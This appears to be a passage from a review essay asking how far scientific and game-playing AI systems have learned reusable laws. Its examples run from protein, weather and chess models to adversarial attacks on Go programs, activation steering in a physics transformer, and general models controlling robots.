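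In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue from the orbit experiment that researchers can't count on extracting a law from a finished network, because the network may never have learned one. They conclude that training itself must encourage reusable mechanisms. Internò and colleagues' results suggest that the orbit network had learned more physics than Posner and colleagues assume. Still, Liu and colleagues changed what a network learned by changing how they trained it, which supports the advice about training. Their result leaves open how to choose the right changes in a field whose laws aren't yet known.

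Language models offer another approach, because they can write down a law and test it. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of invented physical worlds, one model wrote a program for a force that weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, as gravity does, so at least in that case it was not just repeating the law of gravity.

But a good fit is no more reliable a sign of understanding here than with orbits. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scored 14 language models separately on how well their formulas fitted the data and how much of the hidden law they recovered. On the atmospheric carbon dioxide record, GPT-5.5 fitted the data better than the reference solution but recovered only the long-term trend. On a problem about how a material bends different colours of light, it recovered the whole law but fitted the data worse than the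 reference. Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit on a nuclear physics problem, but its formula included a second resonance that the data did not contain.

Prior knowledge may also keep a model from finding the full law. In one task, the hidden law extended the published Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light. All 14 models recovered the published form but not the extension.

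## What protein, weather and game systems have learned

Researchers could compare a network's predictions about planetary orbits with a one-line law. No one-line formula gives the shape of a protein, next week's weather or the best move in chess. But scientists know many consequences of the underlying rules, for instance that a molecule won't stay in a pocket that repels it. They can test a system by changing something that matters under those rules and checking whether its answer changes as it should.

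### Recognising a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. In a cell, the chain settles into a shape with low energy. AlphaFold also uses a clue unrelated to energy. It finds sequences from related proteins and lines them up in an *alignment*. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can favour a matching mutation in the other, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. A system could use this clue very successfully without learning any physics.

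In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) suggested that AlphaFold 2 had also learned an approximate energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence, and that it needed the alignment mainly to search the vast number of possible shapes. To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold candidate structures of varying quality, with each candidate's own amino acids hidden. They then scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely AlphaFold's output matched it.

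On 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each, AlphaFold's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this job, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the program Rosetta. AlphaFold's top choices had an average similarity of 0.933 to the real structures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Without an alignment or a candidate, its own predictions averaged only 0.408, so it could identify good structures that it could not find by itself.

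Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean a score that is best near the true structure, and they don't claim it matches the physical quantity. A system could rank candidates well because it has learned what natural proteins usually look like. Predicting a protein's final shape is also different from predicting how the chain reaches it. In the same year, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane concluded that structure predictors were not learning the physics of folding.

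### Binding sites that can no longer bind

*Co-folding models* predict the structure of a protein together with a molecule attached to it, such as a drug. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether this accuracy depends on the forces that hold the molecule in place.

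Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. The researchers made three versions of the protein, each replacing all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held ATP in place. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket where ATP binds. The third used amino acids with properties unlike the originals.

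All four models tested still put ATP in the glycine pocket. In the phenylalanine pocket, some models shifted the ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then made the same three changes to 285 protein–molecule pairs and ran them through AlphaFold 3. More than half of the molecules it had placed correctly before the changes stayed where they were. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was little help in detecting the problem.

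Masters and colleagues also simulated the physics, and their results make the glycine test less damning than it looks. The original pocket held ATP 61 per cent of the time and the glycine pocket held it 42 per cent of the time, so it was reasonable to predict that ATP would stay in the glycine pocket. The other two pockets never held it, so those predictions were clearly wrong.

The simulations also change the interpretation of a test in which the researchers modified glucose with small chemical groups that should weaken its binding. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulation the altered glucose still bound 81 per cent of the time, and binding fell to 6 per cent only after the second addition. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually, which was arguably closer to the physics.

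The alignment probably explains much of why the models still place the molecule in the destroyed pocket. After 11 changes to a long chain, a search for related proteins is likely to return the same ones as before, and those proteins still have working pockets. Three of the four models made the same mistake with a drug bound to another protein, MEK1, although that structure was not in their training data. The models therefore seem to have learned where proteins of a certain family hold molecules, which is more general than remembering one structure. This rule works well for natural proteins, because evolution tends to preserve useful pockets, but it fails when someone deliberately destroys the pocket.

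This result is compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. They removed the alignment and tested AlphaFold 2 on the protein chain, while Masters and colleagues kept the alignment and tested newer models on attached molecules. A network could contain a rough energy function but rely on family resemblance whenever it can, much as the orbit network seemed to contain information about forces that it didn't use. Repeating the pocket test without alignments would help show whether this happens. Another approach is to study the network's internal steps, as *Match and Correct* (2026) does for the layers of AlphaFold that process the alignment.

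Proteins with two stable shapes are a further test, because a good energy function should score both shapes well. Lymphotactin, for example, switches between two unrelated folds. Chakravarty and Porter reported in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 fails to predict this kind of switching, and *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) treats the failure as a weakness of the wider family of methods. Masters and colleagues cite research that traced predictions of the alternative fold to memorised structures.

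The predictions can still be very useful. According to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, drug searches that started from AlphaFold 2 structures found about as many new binding molecules, of similar quality, as searches that started from experimental structures.

### Disturbing an average atmosphere

AI weather models take in the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the globe and predict the same quantities some hours later. To forecast further ahead, they use each prediction as the input for the next. Pangu-Weather, built by Bi and colleagues, learned to do this from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2017, without any equations of motion.

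Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather situations unlike any in that record. They began with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Since the model would normally turn this average into something else, they subtracted that drift at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average],

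where N is the model's prediction. If the current state is the average, the next state is the average too, so any change must come from a disturbance that the researchers add.

The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards much as they do in the real atmosphere. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented it. In one test, they created an area of low pressure about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, but left out the winds that normally circle it. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. The wind then strengthened and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost along the pressure contours, as it should in the northern hemisphere because of the Earth's rotation. When the researchers repeated the test on the equator, where this effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

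They also tried to start hurricanes. A patch of low pressure grew into a storm only if it was more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below its surroundings, and a strong patch died away when they removed all the water vapour. Both results fit what meteorologists know, including that condensing water vapour powers hurricanes.

A model probably could not do all this by matching whole weather maps to ones it had seen. But Hakim and Masanam compared the results with textbook descriptions, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model, so their tests show that Pangu-Weather responds in the right way but not whether the responses are the right size. The disturbances were unusual but not extreme, so the tests also don't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data.

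### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by controlling a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, an older model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They trained one version on the full record for 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting points.

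They then tested the models on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. The model trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. The model trained on the full data and the one trained with random gaps both did fairly well, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, the model trained without strong storms predicted that the cyclone would weaken. Such a forecast could lead people to expect a moderate storm when a devastating one is coming.

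The model's training data included pressures this low outside the tropics, but those examples didn't help. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds and pressure are related differently. The model had not learned a rule about low pressure that it could apply to every kind of storm.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. This tests near transfer, because cyclones work in much the same way in both basins. Each version forecast that the strong storms excluded from its training would intensify, many of them to pressures well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of 13 storms there. Each version was usually worse than the full version, perhaps because it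 had trained on fewer strong cyclones overall, but far better than the version trained on none. This is encouraging because the model's inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is, so it could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

A physical law could in principle have carried the model beyond the storms it had seen. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

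g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the centre and about 20 degrees from the equator, doubling the wind from 50 to 100 metres per second requires a slope 3.9 times as steep. The same formula applies to weak and strong storms.

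Even when FourCastNet had trained on the full record, its forecasts broke this balance between wind and pressure within about 200 km of a cyclone's centre. That version still forecast strong cyclones fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the other version failed mainly because it had trained on no examples of comparable strength, and that building the balance into the model might not fix the failure.

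### Unprecedented in Dubai but not elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models did this by learning from similar storms in other places, not by extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai. The paper calls this *translocation*.

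To check, they trained GraphCast a little further on altered data, in which similar storms elsewhere never produced more than 30 mm of rain. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still got the winds and pressure patterns right. This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one region to others. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data removed the examples of heavier rain and also taught the model that rain from such storms stops at 30 mm. A model that could extrapolate might have learned that limit too.

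GraphCast also underestimated extreme rain within the range of its training data. For the five heaviest comparable storms in the test period, it forecast 30 to 60 mm when at least 90 mm fell, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. This is partly because training penalises a model twice for putting heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once where it forecast the rain and again where the rain fell. Models learn to avoid this by smoothing out the peaks, so a forecast that is too low doesn't always reflect a failure to extrapolate.

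Learning from other regions also has limits. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases where heat, cold or wind broke the record for a particular place and month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, although one heatwave could produce many of them in neighbouring places. The AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based model on ordinary days but did worse on the records. The further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. Weather that breaks a record in one place and month may be normal in another, so many of these cases should have been easy if the models shared everything they learned between regions.

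Newer systems do better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three models that produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. Across 178 tropical cyclones, the operational versions outperformed the European centre's physics-based forecasts in several respects, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. Another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on a database of past cyclones as well as general weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. All these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't contradict the experiment in which FourCastNet was trained without any.

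One remedy would be to add artificial storms to the training data, though these would be only as realistic as the weather model that produced them. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use a weather model to find small changes in starting conditions that turn real hurricanes into unprecedented ones. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022 to follow a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

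### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in the system's internal numbers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

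The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero's search compares many lines of play, and they looked for directions that were consistently stronger in the line it chose than in those it rejected. To test whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on a few positions that illustrated the concept, and measured how often the weaker version then agreed with the full version about new positions. This training worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

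In one example, most players would develop a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which lets AlphaZero give up its queen later for a lasting advantage.

Four grandmasters with current or former world championship titles tried puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did worse on 2 and showed no change on 3.

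The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero moves, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger ideas. It also counted only AlphaZero's own choice as correct. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, says that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one.

Even so, the new puzzles used different positions, so memorising the earlier answers would not have helped. This and the results from the weaker network suggest that AlphaZero has reusable ideas about chess as well as a store of positions. They may not be the compact ideas that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, because Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the examples of a single concept had in common.

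### Rings of stones in Go

A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on strong Go programs, which misjudge groups that form a ring. The attacker lets the program surround a small group, then surrounds the program's ring from the outside. The program does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring.

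The researchers found this weakness by training a second program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The second program won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that ran 4,096 search steps per move, and it could still win when KataGo ran 10 million steps per move. More search probably helps so little because KataGo's network makes the same misjudgement at many points in the search. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Novices can learn to defend against it.

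KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the new version learned to beat the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One used a larger ring and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 search steps per move. Another used no ring and led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

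Tseng and colleagues also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. By the end, their defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, found another kind of ring and won 81 per cent of games when the defender ran 512 search steps per move. To a person, the differences between these rings are subtle and make them no harder to handle, but the defender had to learn about each kind separately.

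The defences stopped known attacks and made new ones harder to find when the defender searched deeply, but none taught a program to understand rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the local focus of convolutional networks might be the cause, so they trained a professional-level program with a transformer instead. It had the same weakness. They now think the most likely cause is self-play, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may rarely face a threat it is bad at recognising. AlphaZero also learned by self-play, so the same method can produce ideas new to world champions yet miss one that a beginner can learn.

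### How far the learning reaches

| Field | Test | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Rank candidate structures without an alignment; alter binding sites | Correlation of 0.925 with true quality | Over half of the correctly placed molecules stayed put after changes to the site |
| Weather | Remove strong cyclones from training | Some skill when they were missing from one ocean only | Forecasts barely passed 980 hPa when they were missing everywhere |
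| Chess | Teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters | Puzzles solved rose from 25 to 47 per cent | No improvement on 5 of 13 concepts |
| Go | Train new attackers against defended programs | Defences stopped most known attacks | A new ring attack won 81 per cent of games |

These systems have learned reusable relationships, but only over a limited range. They do well when a new case works the same way as their training cases, even if it is in another ocean or on an unfamiliar chessboard. They do badly when a case is more extreme than anything similar in training, or when a normally reliable clue, such as a protein's family, doesn't match the physics. This is more flexible than the separate routines that Kilov attributes to experts, but the weather model stalled at 980 hPa, which suggests that it had not learned a compact law of cyclones.

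Ordinary accuracy scores may not show where a system stops being reliable. The FourCastNet version trained without any strong cyclones forecast everyday global weather about as accurately as the version trained on the full record.

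## Whether what is learned in one field carries over to another

FourCastNet could apply some of what it had learned about cyclones in one ocean to storms in another, but the same physics governs cyclones in both. Ho's plan for an AI polymath depends on transfer between different sciences.

Researchers have looked for transfer between fields in two ways. Some examine a model's internals to see whether it represents different fields similarly. Others train a model on one task and measure whether it gets better at another. Only a gain in performance counts as transfer, so similar representations make transfer more plausible but don't show that it has happened. For example, a Go network and a chess network might encode threats in much the same pattern of numbers, but if each had learned its game from scratch, learning one game would not have improved play at the other. Even in a single network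 that played both games, the shared pattern might have no effect on its chess moves.

### Adding and removing vortices

Polymathic AI, the collaboration that Ho founded, has built a large transformer called Walrus that models a range of physical systems. Walrus was trained on the Well, a 15-terabyte collection of 16 kinds of simulation, including fluids, exploding stars, sound waves and some biological systems. It takes a sequence of past states and predicts the next one.

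Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, looked for a representation of rotation that Walrus uses across these systems. They started with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. Under some conditions the boundary between the layers rolls up into vortices, and under others the flow stays smooth. The researchers ran both kinds of simulation through Walrus and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, just before the stage that produces the output. They put these numbers on a common scale, averaged them for each group and subtracted:

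vortex direction = mean activations with vortices − mean activations without vortices.

Subtracting one group's average from the other's should largely cancel out whatever the two groups have in common. If Walrus had only two internal numbers, and they averaged 5 and 2 in flows with vortices but 1 and 2 in smooth flows, the vortex direction would be (5 − 1, 2 − 2), or (4, 0).

The researchers then added the direction back while Walrus was making a new prediction:

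new activations = old activations + α × vortex direction, suitably scaled.

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α subtracts the direction. They then rescaled the activations to their original overall size, so that only the pattern changed. Walrus turned the altered activations into its next predicted state and continued predicting from that state.

Subtracting the direction removed two large vortices from a shear flow, more completely as the strength increased. This is weak evidence by itself. Walrus predicts how each state will change, and the flow began smooth, so anything that stopped it from changing would also have kept it smooth. Adding the direction is a better test. In a flow that should have stayed smooth, a low α produced small disturbances and an α of 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. Fear and colleagues used the same method to find a direction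 that blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and another that made vortices form earlier or later.

They then applied the vortex direction from shear flow to three other systems. They averaged it over all positions because the systems' grids have different shapes, and this removed any information about where a vortex should form. In a fluid heated from below, adding the direction made convection patterns larger and made them form earlier, while subtracting it made them smaller and delayed them. In a compressible gas, adding it produced more and larger swirls, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices would be expected.

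The third system was a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse, with no moving fluid and therefore no vortices in the usual sense. Adding the direction still turned small travelling spots, called gliders, into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract idea of rotation that applies beyond fluids.

That is possible, but this chemical system also forms spirals without steering at other settings, and the Well includes simulations of this. The intervention may only have pushed Walrus from one pattern it had already learned to another. Adding random directions of the same strength would show how easily gliders turn into spirals.

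Fear and colleagues also doubt whether the steered simulations are physically valid. Walrus might be introducing a realistic disturbance and correctly computing its consequences, following altered but consistent physics, or just making the picture look more like a vortex. The pressure and velocity changed along with the visible pattern, which suggests real physics. But some results look wrong. When the steering direction kept its information about position, subtracting it from a shear flow inverted the pressure pattern, although removing a vortex should flatten it. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting this version both increased convection. Flows far from forming a vortex needed such strong steering that their pressure and velocity became unphysical.

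The researchers judged these results by eye. A stricter test would check whether the steered flows still conserved mass and momentum. Walrus was trained on data from all four systems, so the experiment can show that it represents them in related ways, but not that learning about shear flow improved its predictions for the chemical system. Testing that would require training a second Walrus without shear flow and comparing the two models' errors on the chemical system.

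### Separate representations of motion

Results from models trained on video are less clear-cut. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two such models, VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2, the latter of which uses the design LeCun favours. It compared their ability to recognise which way a ball is moving with their ability to detect impossible events, such as an object vanishing or suddenly reversing its path. The two abilities might be expected to share a variable, since the physics engine in a computer game would calculate each object's velocity once and use it for both.

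In V-JEPA 2, the abilities to detect impossible events and to identify direction both emerged about a third of the way through the network's layers. At that depth, a probe's accuracy at detecting impossible events jumped from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to between 85 and 95 per cent. But the network encoded the two kinds of information almost separately. Only 7 to 13 per cent of the representation of impossible events overlapped with the representation of direction, about as much as expected by chance.

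Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model does not reuse direction to detect impossible events, but their evidence doesn't quite rule out such reuse. A network could use direction to work out whether an event is possible and then store the answer separately from the direction.

The two abilities did depend on some of the same processing. When the researchers stopped certain components of the network from combining information from nearby parts of the video, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Accuracy at recognising still images hardly changed. So a network can use the same processing for two tasks even if the representations it uses for them have little in common, and looking only for shared representations would miss this.

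Steering was also harder than in Walrus. Changing one internal direction left the ball's apparent motion more than 80 degrees from the target, hardly better than the 90 degrees expected from random guessing. Changing dozens of directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. Joseph and colleagues think the models differ because of their training data and objectives. Their test was also stricter, because it measured an angle, whereas Walrus only had to produce something that looked like a vortex.

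### Agreement between models of matter

Comparing models that different teams trained separately can also provide evidence of shared representations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 such models. Some take the 3D positions of atoms as input, and others take chemical formulas written as text, protein sequences or protein structures. The comparison also included general language models. The researchers gave the models the same structures from five datasets, which covered small molecules, larger molecules, proteins and two collections of materials. They then saved the numbers in each model's last internal layer.

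The numbers themselves can't be compared directly, because two models may use different numbers to encode the same information. The main measure instead asks whether two models agree about which structures are alike. If ethanol is close to methanol in one model, it should be close to methanol in the other. The measure is

similarity = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) × A(L, L)).

K holds the similarity of every pair of structures in the first model, and L holds the same for the second. A(K, L) multiplies the two values for each pair and adds the results, counting only pairs that are close neighbours in both models. "Close" usually meant among the 25 nearest out of 50,000. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none.

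Models that take in the same kind of data agreed strongly. Text-based models agreed less with models that use atomic positions, but still more than language and vision models did in the best results reported earlier. General language models given molecules as text agreed with the atomic models about as well as models trained specifically on chemical text did. For proteins, sequence and structure models were almost twice as similar as the best pairs of text-based and atomic models for small molecules.

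On 1,000 materials, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to that of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

Shared training data could explain part of the trend. UMA Medium and many of the other models had trained on the collection that supplied the test materials, which would make them more accurate and more alike. On familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. But within a single family of models trained on the same data, the larger and more accurate models were also more similar to UMA Medium, which shared training data doesn't explain.

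The results were very different when models trained mainly on materials had to handle large molecules unlike those in their training data. Nearly all predicted energies poorly, yet they represented the molecules in much the same way. To measure this, the researchers took each molecule's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how it ranked among the neighbours in another. It usually ranked high, so the models contained similar information, but that information left out much of what they needed for good predictions. The models resembled each other according to their design rather than their training data, so the agreement probably reflected how people had built them more than anything they had learned about molecules.

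Conversely, a model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate models. Agreement between representations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Where models agree and predict well, they may have learned the same regularities independently, without anything carrying over from one field to another.

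Edamadaka and colleagues also mention work that comes closer to transfer. In one case, a model that generates the shapes of molecules learned much faster when its developers encouraged its representation to match that of an existing atomic model. However, both models deal with molecules.

### Practice at stacking blocks

In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well Qwen3-VL-8B performed on tasks using simulated pictures of towers with two to four coloured blocks. The model has 8 billion parameters and takes in images and text. In half of the tasks the top block was off-centre, and in the others a block lay on the floor beside the tower.

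Each copy of the model trained on one of four tasks, using 10,000 pictures. The first task was to say whether a tower with an off-centre top block was stable. The second was to give the sideways distance that would centre the top block. In the other two, the block was on the floor, and the model had to give either the sideways distance to the tower or both the sideways and upward distances needed to place the block on top.

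Some copies learned from correct answers, while others learned by trial and error, receiving a higher reward the closer they moved the block to the best position. The best possible average reward on the distance tasks was 20. The researchers expected trial and error to teach more general physics, since children seem to learn about objects partly by playing with them.

| Trained to | Tested on | Reward after trial and error | Reward after correct answers |
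|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centre the top block | Sideways distance for the floor block | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Give the floor block's sideways distance | Centring the top block | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Give both distances for the floor block | Sideways distance only | 5.4 | 19.3 |

With both methods, the model got nearly perfect results on the distance task it had practised. But a model that could centre the top block could not centre a block on the floor, even though the main difference was that the floor block started further away. In the last row, the trial-and-error model often gave two numbers when the question asked for one. Its average rose to 12.8 when only valid answers were counted, so part of its failure came from the form of its answers rather than the physics.

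Centring the top block of a tower and judging whether the tower is stable both depend only on how far the block is from the centre. Yet a model trained with correct answers to centre the block judged stability correctly only 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Models trained to judge stability did no better on 100 photographs of real wooden towers, with 59 or 60 per cent correct. That is below the human average and, with so few photographs, barely distinguishable from guessing.

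The study also shows that looking only inside a model can be misleading. Even before the extra training, probes could read both the stability of a tower and the position of its top block from the model's internal numbers, partly because a few pixels across the middle of each picture reveal the answer. But training on one task didn't teach the model to use this information for others.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did find transfer when they measured how fast a model learned. They gave a little training on stability to an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that had already learned to centre the top block. It reached high accuracy after a few steps, sooner than a copy without the earlier practice. This meets the usual definition of transfer, but the faster learning may have come from familiarity with the pictures. A fairer comparison would be with a copy that had practised naming the top block's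 colour in the same pictures, because it would be equally familiar with them but would have learned nothing about balance.

They also trained this older model first on the sideways distance for the floor block and then on stability with the top block. Afterwards it could do both tasks, but it still could not centre the top block, which required only a skill from the first task and the kind of picture used in the second. Krakauer and colleagues would count this as a failure to reuse what was learned in the way they consider intelligent.

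The models were small by current standards, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The results are good evidence that narrow training can produce narrow skills, but much weaker evidence about general models trained on many thousands of tasks.

### What an untrained network can do

A good score in a new field means little unless we know what the system would have scored without its earlier training. In *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026) trained a network entirely on radio signals and then froze it. For each of 15 other tasks, involving speech, music, earthquakes, text, images and video, they trained only a simple classifier on the network's output. The average accuracy was 77.7 per cent, which looks like remarkable far transfer.

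But the same network with random, untrained parameters averaged 68.2 per cent, so radio training added about 9.5 percentage points. A random network still gives different outputs for different inputs, and the classifier can learn a good deal from those differences. Two of the 15 tasks used radio signals. On the other 13, training raised the average from 69.0 to 75.6 per cent, a gain of 6.6 points.

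The gain was also uneven. Radio training raised accuracy at identifying speakers from 60.5 to 90.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from 91.8 to 79.2 per cent, which is negative transfer. Across the four image tasks, the trained network was nearly three points worse on average than the untrained one. Speech and radio are both waves that vary over time, whereas Botero and colleagues had to flatten each image into a long line of pixels. Radio training helped most where the new signals resembled radio signals, so its best results are closer to near transfer than the variety of subjects suggests.

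A convincing test of transfer also needs to compare models trained with equal amounts of data and computing. A model trained on a million fluid simulations and then on 1,000 genomes might beat one trained on the genomes alone only because it had more training. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained first on a million examples that have no useful connection to genomes, and then on the same 1,000 genomes. If both models did equally well, the fluid simulations would have provided no particular advantage.

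The two fields must also be separate, which is hard to establish for a general model. If the model has read thousands of genetics papers, it can do well on genomes without using anything it learned about fluids.

### General models in control of robots

The most impressive performance by models outside the fields they mainly trained on is currently in robotics. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, has begun to measure this, first with physical robot arms and then with a simulated humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* presents the humanoid test, in which language models can practise before controlling the robot in ten household and industrial tasks.

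*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a general model with specialist robot systems. Its system, RoboDawn, lets the general model control robot arms without further training. The model sees camera images with a grid drawn on them and issues simple commands, such as moving the gripper 10 centimetres along one axis, turning it or closing it. Ordinary software converts each command into joint movements. The model then looks at the result and decides what to do next.

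On 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time without seeing a demonstration of the task and 73.6 per cent after seeing one. The robot model π0.5, which had trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, succeeded 46.0 per cent of the time. Weaker general models did worse than Astra when given one demonstration, with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding 43.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest, 14.4 per cent. The GPT models had no special training for the tasks, so better general abilities seem to have made them better at controlling robots.

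The skills that carried over were mostly about deciding what to do. When Gemini 3.8 Flash controlled real robot arms, they put a block in a basket in 9 of 10 attempts and stacked blocks in 5 of 10, but never folded a cloth neatly enough to count as a success. Folding requires a lot of turning, and Guo and colleagues suspect that the model's training data rarely describe such movements. The system also struggled with tasks that needed high precision. In a timing test with another model, each decision took nearly 10 seconds and the movement that followed took about 2.

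*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier models at Anthropic and found that success depended heavily on how much of the movement the model had to control. When models specified each movement of a simulated arm's hand, they completed 0 to 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks. None could make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model was thinking. In real time, controlling the joints would have required about 83 decisions a second, and the models could make less than one.

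A low score didn't always mean that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. On ten of the arm tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could point a cursor at an object to learn what the object was and how far away it was. Older Claude models did better with written descriptions of the scene than with the images themselves, so at least part of their difficulty was in interpreting what they saw. A failure to transfer can come from how a model takes in a new task or gives its answer, as when the block-stacking model lost points for giving two numbers instead of one.

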